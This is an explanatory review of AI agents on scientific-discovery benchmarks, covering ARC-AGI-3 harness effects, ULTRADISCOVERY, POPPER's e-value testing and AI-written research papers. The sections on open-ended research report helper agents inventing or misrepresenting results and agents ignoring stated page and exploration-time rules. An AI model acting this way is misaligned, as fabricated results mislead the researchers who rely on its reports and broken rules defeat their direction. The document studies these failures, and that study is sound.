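ARC-AGI-3 also withholds the rules, but it gives models a reason to look for them. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes 135 games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and has to win, but not what counts as winning or what its few controls do, so the model has to find out by acting. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones.

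The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike existing ones. Ten people played each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they saw it. So the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person would solve them all.

The score rewards economy as well as success. For each completed level it is

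level score = (h ÷ a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is roughly the median for people who completed the level. (A cap limits the credit for beating people.) If people need 10 actions and a model needs 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished ones score zero. A model could get about 30% overall by finishing every level with 1.8 times as many actions as people, or by finishing fewer levels more efficiently.

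OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% by this measure on the 25 public games. The models' scores below come from a harder set that the foundation keeps semi-private.

| Model | Result in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | At launch in March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September, Standard harness | 62.7% |
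| GPT-6 Astra | September, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what the model can remember between actions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories so that they still fit. The first four rows all use the Standard harness, so they can be compared with each other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%.

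Memory makes a large difference to scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and eventually deleted the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none.

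A model that can work out the rules may therefore still score low under the Standard harness because it keeps poor records. Experimental work also requires good notes, so the stricter test still measures something useful. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's results by saying it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

The jump to 30% may be real progress in reasoning, as ARC Prize believes. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten. But a developer could also raise a model's score by training it on many similar games. ARC Prize suspects that this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Gemini 3 used the right colour for each number in a puzzle, although the prompt didn't include the colour code. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize deliberately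 made the private games different from the public ones, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Some of the AI systems' early difficulty may also have come from trouble seeing the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public games in short strings of text, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the AI systems in these versions. The conversion couldn't preserve every spatial puzzle, so the text games may have been easier in other ways. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that perception wasn't the main limit. With a harness that other researchers designed around a few public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

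Astra's near-perfect score contrasts with its seven discoveries in LongChang, and one likely reason is feedback. A game moves on when the player completes a level, so a stuck player knows something is missing. In LongChang's room, the explorer gets no sign that it has overlooked a law or found only half of one. Astra also learned to predict nearly every altered law in SciGame, where it knew there was a law to find. But LongChang also requires a written law with evidence, and nobody has measured how well people do there, so feedback is at most part of the explanation.

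### New games taken for old ones

Before the scores rose, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written solution for each game, and a person checked the findings.

The models repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. ARC Prize concludes that the models based a theory of the whole game on a slight visual resemblance, then wasted actions testing moves from the familiar game. Here the models reverted to familiar rules without overriding any instruction, since only the screen could show that those rules were wrong.

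The most common problem was that models noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, Opus had learned by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never used the two actions together to copy the target pattern.

Completing an early level also did not always mean that the model understood the game. Opus completed the first level of another game in 37 actions while working from the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept building on that theory and never recovered.

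ARC Prize found that Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 kept considering new ones. In a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. OpenAI's later finding offers another explanation. If the harness had deleted GPT-5.5's earlier reasoning, the model may have been guessing again what kind of game it was playing. Its comments came from a special mode in which it was asked to describe its thinking, not from the runs that produced its official score.

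The analysis doesn't measure how often each familiar game led to a wrong move. A model can compare a game to Tetris without playing it as Tetris, so a count of moves that make sense only in the familiar game would be stronger evidence.

### Giving up a theory without replacing it

An investigator who notices that the usual theory fails still needs to find a better one. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ULTRADISCOVERY*, tested this step in an invented world with five areas, each with its own objects and instruments. The agent here is asked to explain why activity across the world regularly stalls, and then to predict three readings after a new intervention. But it isn't given the concepts it needs to answer.

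A tutorial first teaches a theory in which every visible object is a separate individual that works at its own rate. The theory predicts the tutorial's cases exactly but fails outside the tutorial, where several objects can be the same hidden individual. A hidden individual acts through one of its objects at each time step, taking them in turn, so an object that shares an individual with two others works only every third step. The stall happens when scheduled maintenance merges 36 objects into nine individuals, which leaves most of the objects idle at any moment.

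Each area's readings also have a plausible local explanation, such as a power shortage or a priority list, so an agent can patch the old theory five times without seeing that all the readings share one cause.

Eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, played 12 versions of the world with 200 actions each. When they had to find the concepts themselves, they rejected the tutorial's claim about separate individuals in 46.1% of runs on average. None proposed the hidden individuals. No agent in DiscoverPhysics proposed the invisible particles either.

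So the models weren't simply clinging to the theory they had been taught. In nearly half the runs they saw that it was wrong and had nothing to put in its place. (Li and colleagues could count only ideas that the agents wrote in their notes.)

Some agents also received a description of the hidden law that left out the details. These agents intervened in the world about three times as often as agents without the description (14.8 times per run compared with 5.0), but established only about one more of the 18 available findings. Their notes repeated most of the law's main ideas, but they gathered complete evidence for at least one of those ideas in only 3 of 261 runs.

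Telling agents to test their ideas had a similarly limited effect. Li and colleagues tried a procedure in which the agent keeps rival explanations and looks for tests that could refute them. The number of runs in which the agent never intervened fell from 18 of 39 to 5 of 39, but agents made only about a quarter of a finding more on average. Comparable instructions helped much more in Jhaveri and colleagues' number game, perhaps because players of that game can state the right rule in ordinary terms, such as "all odd".

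Two newer systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, established 7.6 and 7.1 findings per run, compared with 3.5 for the other models on the same versions of the world. Each worked in its developer's own coding software, which may explain some of the difference, as it did in ARC-AGI-3. Without help, neither system proposed that the hidden individuals existed, although Fable rewrote its explanation using new variables in five of eight runs.

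No system predicted all three readings exactly within 200 actions, although a scripted solution needs only 39. With 600 actions, Fable succeeded once, after receiving both the description of the law and records that gathered the scattered evidence in one place. Li and colleagues haven't yet tested people in this world, so it is unclear how many would think of the hidden individuals.

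## Testing hypotheses on real research data

People who build a simulated world know its hidden laws, so they can check an agent's answer. Scientists working with real data usually don't have a known answer, so they have to judge a conclusion by the tests behind it. Several studies therefore examine how agents test hypotheses as well as what they conclude.

### Adding up evidence from several tests

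*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presented POPPER, a system of language-model agents that tests a stated hypothesis on existing datasets. POPPER is named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that experiments can refute a hypothesis but can't prove it.

POPPER tries to refute the *null hypothesis*, the claim that an effect doesn't exist. One hypothesis in the paper is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. The null hypothesis is that ZAP70 doesn't regulate it. If the agents reject a null hypothesis that is true, they make a *Type I error*, or false alarm. The system's *power* is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the effect is real.

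A statistical test produces a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. An agent that runs one test and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below 0.05 has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the agent can run up to five independent tests and stop at the first p-value below 0.05, that chance rises to 23% (1 − 0.95⁵).

To allow repeated testing, POPPER converts each p-value into an *e-value*, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The conversion is

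e = κ · p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The paper's worked example fits κ = 0.5, which gives

e = 0.5 ÷ √p

If the null hypothesis is true, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the average of 0.5 ÷ √p over that range is 1.

POPPER multiplies the e-values from successive tests. For example, three tests with p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.0625 give e-values of 5, 2.5 and 2, whose product is 25. If the null hypothesis is true, the product also averages at most 1, so it can reach 20 at most one time in 20. If it did so more often, those cases alone would push the average above 1. A threshold of 20 therefore keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%, and 25 passes it. This limit holds even if the agents check the product after every test and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

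In return, the method requires strong evidence. A single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 or lower to reach 20 on its own, and any p-value above 0.25 lowers the product.

Huang and colleagues allowed a false alarm rate of 10%, which makes the threshold 10. This is how the evidence on ZAP70 built up:

| Test | p-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins involved in interleukin-2 signalling? | 1.0 | 0.5 |
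| Does ZAP70's activity vary with that of interleukin-2 genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that affect ZAP70's activity also affect interleukin-2 signalling? | none | none |
| Do rare variants of ZAP70 go with immune traits related to interleukin-2? | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

The last product is half of what the three p-values give, which would make sense if the missing result counted as a p-value of 1. Both figures pass the threshold.

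### Shuffled data

One POPPER agent designs each test, and a separate model scores how relevant it is to the hypothesis. If the score is high enough, another agent writes and runs the code. The designer sees the names and descriptions of the tables but not the full data, so it can't choose a test because the result already looks striking. (The published prompt does mention example rows, so the separation isn't quite complete.)

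The researchers took 86 published findings from DiscoveryBench, a collection covering sociology, biology, the humanities, economics, engineering and the study of science. They also used 22 tables with about 85 million records to test whether particular genes regulate either of two immune signals, interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma.

To create cases where the null hypothesis was true, they shuffled the values within each column of each table separately, which removed the connection between columns. The table shows the results in per cent, averaged over five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. IL-2 and IFN-γ are the two immune signals.

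| Method | False alarms, published findings | False alarms, IL-2 | False alarms, IFN-γ | Power, published findings | Power, IL-2 | Power, IFN-γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent (ReAct) | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Coding agent with self-criticism | 11.7 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 47.6 | 18.3 | 6.7 |
| POPPER with Fisher's method | 31.1 | 26.4 | 17.3 | 74.1 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4 | 34.0 | 30.0 | 61.0 | 89.7 | 71.7 |
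| POPPER | 10.3 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 63.8 | 58.0 | 59.1 |

POPPER kept its false alarm rate close to the 10% limit and detected far more real effects than the ordinary coding agents. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, detected even more, but its false alarm rate was well above the limit.

Shuffled data can also expose an agent that answers from prior knowledge. Even if a published finding is true, the shuffled tables no longer support it, so an agent that accepts it raises a false alarm. But the researchers used shuffling to measure error rates, and their list of failure types doesn't include answering from memory. A simple coding agent based on o1, an early reasoning model, raised false alarms on 24.8% of the shuffled published findings. It may have remembered the findings or just used poor statistics.

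POPPER's researchers evidently expected some conflict between what a model remembers and what the data show. The model that writes the final summary has to answer "False" when the tests don't reject the null hypothesis, "EVEN IF YOU BELIEVE THE STATEMENT IS TRUE". This "False" means "not shown", since the three to five tests the researchers allowed can easily fail to reject the null hypothesis even when the statement is true.

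Shuffling also removes misleading patterns that real data contains. For example, two genes may be active in the same tissues only because both work in blood cells, and an agent could mistake this for one gene regulating the other. POPPER's false alarm rate might therefore be higher on real data.

### What the guarantee assumes

The 10% limit is a mathematical guarantee, but only if the tests meet these conditions:

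- If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every individual test is true too.
- Every p-value is valid, and the agents neither trained on the data nor used it to choose the test.
- The decision to stop depends only on the data used so far.

POPPER's stopping rule satisfies the last condition, but the others depend on the language model and its training. Three of the researchers rated 90 proposed tests and found 77% strongly relevant to the main hypothesis, while the automatic checker passed about 85%. In one false alarm, the agents planned to test whether variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The code instead looked up how strongly variants affect RAB39A's own activity in one type of white blood cell, so the tiny p-value it produced was not evidence about interleukin-2.

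The guarantee can fail with a weaker model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same system raised false alarms on 78% of the shuffled interleukin-2 tasks.

Many of these datasets are public, so it is also hard to be sure that a model hasn't trained on them. A model might choose a test because it has memorized a pattern in the table, even one that arose by chance. Shuffled data can't reveal this problem, because having memorized the original table doesn't help a model with the shuffled one.

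POPPER did about as well as nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians on the interleukin-2 tasks, and finished 9.7 times faster. The participants could search the internet for help with code and statistics but not for the answer. The comparison used only 18 tasks, nine with a real effect and nine without, so it could have missed a sizeable difference. Two of the participants also described themselves as beginners in analysing genetic data.

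Most accepted hypotheses can be false even when the false alarm rate is low. Suppose a laboratory gives POPPER 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. With 60% power and a 10% false alarm rate, it would accept 6 true hypotheses and 9 false ones. Huang and colleagues warn against acting on POPPER's results as if they were established discoveries.

### How agents reason without such rules

POPPER's rules control how evidence changes the verdict, while Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied agents that had to decide for themselves what to do with their evidence. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks used real data or real instruments, including an atomic force microscope, and others were simulated.

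Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the steps in a sample of the agents' written records, or *traces*, marking where an agent stated a hypothesis, ran a test, received evidence, made a judgement, or committed to an answer. It had to support each label with a quotation from the trace. It also drew arrows between steps, for example from a test to its result and from the result to a judgement. A program searched these diagrams for patterns, such as evidence that the agent never used. On a sample of 25 traces, human experts agreed with 95.7% of the model's labels.

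In the table, "ignored evidence" means that an agent obtained a result and went on without using it.

| Kind of task | Domains | Traces with ignored evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a workflow | Molecular simulation, building models of catalyst surfaces, predicting material properties with machine learning, operating a microscope | 82% |
| Planning | Finding a way to synthesise a molecule | 66% |
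| Testing hypotheses | Identifying molecules from spectra, identifying metal ions in a solution, working out a hidden electrical circuit | 60% |
| All | | 68% |

In 26% of traces, agents revised a belief because evidence refuted it. They made a claim without testing it in 53% of traces, and they used several independent tests to evaluate the same hypothesis in only 7%.

One agent proposed a molecule that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. The agent noted the difference and submitted the molecule anyway. Another agent retrieved a list of 20 possible molecules that included the right one, then guessed without looking at the list.

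The percentages are harder to interpret than these examples. The coding instructions count every tool output as evidence, including routine messages, and some outputs can be ignored without harm. This may be why the rate of ignored evidence is highest for workflows. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct also has nothing to revise, so the ideal rate of refutation-driven revision is below 100%. It would help to code human scientists' notes in the same way.

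An appendix gives much worse figures for two of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both ignored evidence in 88% of traces, and they revised their hypotheses in response to refuting evidence in only 4% and 1%, respectively. This difference makes the exact rates uncertain, though it may come from the third model or from another way of counting.

### The model and the software around it

To test whether better software could fix these problems, Ríos-García and colleagues also ran each model in two *scaffolds*, another name for harnesses. They measured the models' reasoning ability with separate questions for each domain, and estimated that it accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5%.

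Software might matter more in other comparisons. The two scaffolds here differed mainly in how the model wrote its actions, and neither made it follow a procedure like POPPER's, whereas the models differed widely in ability.

In a further experiment, the researchers started agents with some of the steps from an earlier run. On workflow tasks, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve results. On identifying molecules and ions, and on planning a synthesis, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. When they received most of a failed run, their success at identifying molecules and ions fell to 12% or less. The researchers think the earlier mistakes anchored the agents' reasoning. In the ion task, however, the program repeated the old steps on a limited sample, so the agent may also have had less of it left to test.

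Even without these interventions, the agents were unreliable on the two identification tasks. The probability that four to six independent attempts would all succeed was below 5%. Two of the three models were old by 2026 standards, so newer models may do better.

### Writing down beliefs and evidence

If agents lose track of their evidence, one remedy is to make them keep a formal record. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, developed the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol for this purpose. An agent using it works like this:

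1. It registers a hypothesis, a prediction that a test could check, and the probability that the hypothesis is true.
2. It runs a test and attaches the result as evidence.
3. It states whether the evidence is trustworthy. If so, it can enter a new probability and explain the change.
4. It can mark the hypothesis as supported once the probability is at least 0.8, or as refuted once it is at most 0.2. It can also shelve the hypothesis and give a reason.

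The registry keeps every entry, so a researcher can later see what led the agent to change its conclusion. LongChang similarly accepts a law only if the recorded experiments support it.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on three questions about crystals. The agent had to find out which crystal structure a particular simulation program favours for each compound in a family, and explain why. In one case, the agent gave a plausible textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, lowered this to 0.14 after testing, and marked the explanation as refuted.

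They then compared an agent using the protocol with an ordinary planning agent on one question. Both agents used GPT-5.5, and each ran three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief. The agent with the protocol regularly went from evidence to a new probability and then to a verdict.

This shows that the record improved, but not that the results did, because Takahara and Mizoguchi compared the steps the agents took, not the accuracy of their answers. The comparison also favours the protocol somewhat, because only the agent with the protocol had a tool for entering probabilities. That agent checked its final rules by predicting the structures of compounds it hadn't yet examined, but the planning agent's rules might have predicted them equally well.

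The protocol also relies heavily on the agent's judgement, because the agent decides whether its evidence is trustworthy and how far to change the probability. In one example, the agent lowered the probability from 0.35 to 0.16 after a single piece of evidence. By the odds rule used for the polluted lake, this is correct only if the evidence was nearly three times as likely under a false hypothesis as under a true one, which the registry doesn't require the agent to show.

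No hypothesis that the agent initially gave a probability above 0.7 ended up below 0.5. The agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that warranted them, or it may have shown confirmation bias by testing the hypotheses it already thought likely too leniently. Takahara and Mizoguchi mention both explanations and suggest that an independent agent could check the evidence.

Weaker models followed less of the protocol. GPT-5.5 either reached a verdict on each hypothesis or shelved it, while GPT-5.4-mini left 36% open on average. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached any results to the hypotheses.

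### Unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents much more freedom. They chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. For each one, an agent had to answer the central question and write its own paper, which an author of the original then reviewed.

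One question was whether a model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing its parameters. For the other, the agent had to design an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when unfamiliar data made TabPFN less accurate, but not when the data changed without reducing accuracy.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8. It had six days (including a 24-hour extension), $3,000 for using the model, and credit for experiments on rented processors. It could use the web and give tasks to other agents. Its instructions included getting reviews from AI tools and revising the paper.

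The agents did the engineering well. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for a few problems, such as a software bug. Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas.

The agents also reported their results honestly. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases where a helper agent invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent caught all five. In the personality project, the agent compared its method with a rival under equal training conditions and accepted the result, which overturned the paper's main claim.

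The reviewers still rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

In the TabPFN project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well enough, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The agent's measurements were probably right, since Nguyen had found in his own work that these particular signals don't work, but testing a few signals doesn't show that all others would fail.

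The personality project had a weak test. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and measured success largely by counting words typical of that trait. A model trained on cheerful text will probably use more cheerful words even if its behaviour is otherwise unchanged. The reviewer, David Africa, called the measure potentially circular. He also criticised the agent for choosing its traits by hand and using small training sets without much justification.

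Both agents gave up their more ambitious ideas quickly. In the personality project, the agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but settled on the first after five hours. In the TabPFN project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. Their own AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but never started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

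### Rules the agents knew but didn't follow

Some failures were simple breaches of instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review. Each agent had one credit for the best AI reviewing tool, and one agent never used it. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents acknowledged the rules on exploration time early on and then ignored them. This suggests that the agents understood the rules but failed to follow them, though the rules did allow a helper agent to end the exploration early.

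The researchers blame the length of the projects, because instructions can get lost when the software summarises earlier work. The software bug may have made this worse. It forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN project and 5 in the personality project, and each restart lost part of the agent's working history. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts affected the outcome much, because the papers had similar faults despite the different numbers of restarts.

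Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers weren't impartial. They knew an AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. However, the agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. The agents had to produce a paper and had no option to report that they had no good answer, which may have encouraged the overstated negative result on TabPFN.

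The researchers repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding software. This agent used a real dataset that had changed over time or between settings, whereas the earlier one had relied mostly on artificial changes. But it spent nearly all its money trying out hypotheses, and began larger experiments on its best idea only when most of the money was gone. It ran out of money after just over two days, with almost 100 hours left, and its paper again reported a negative result from experiments that were too small.
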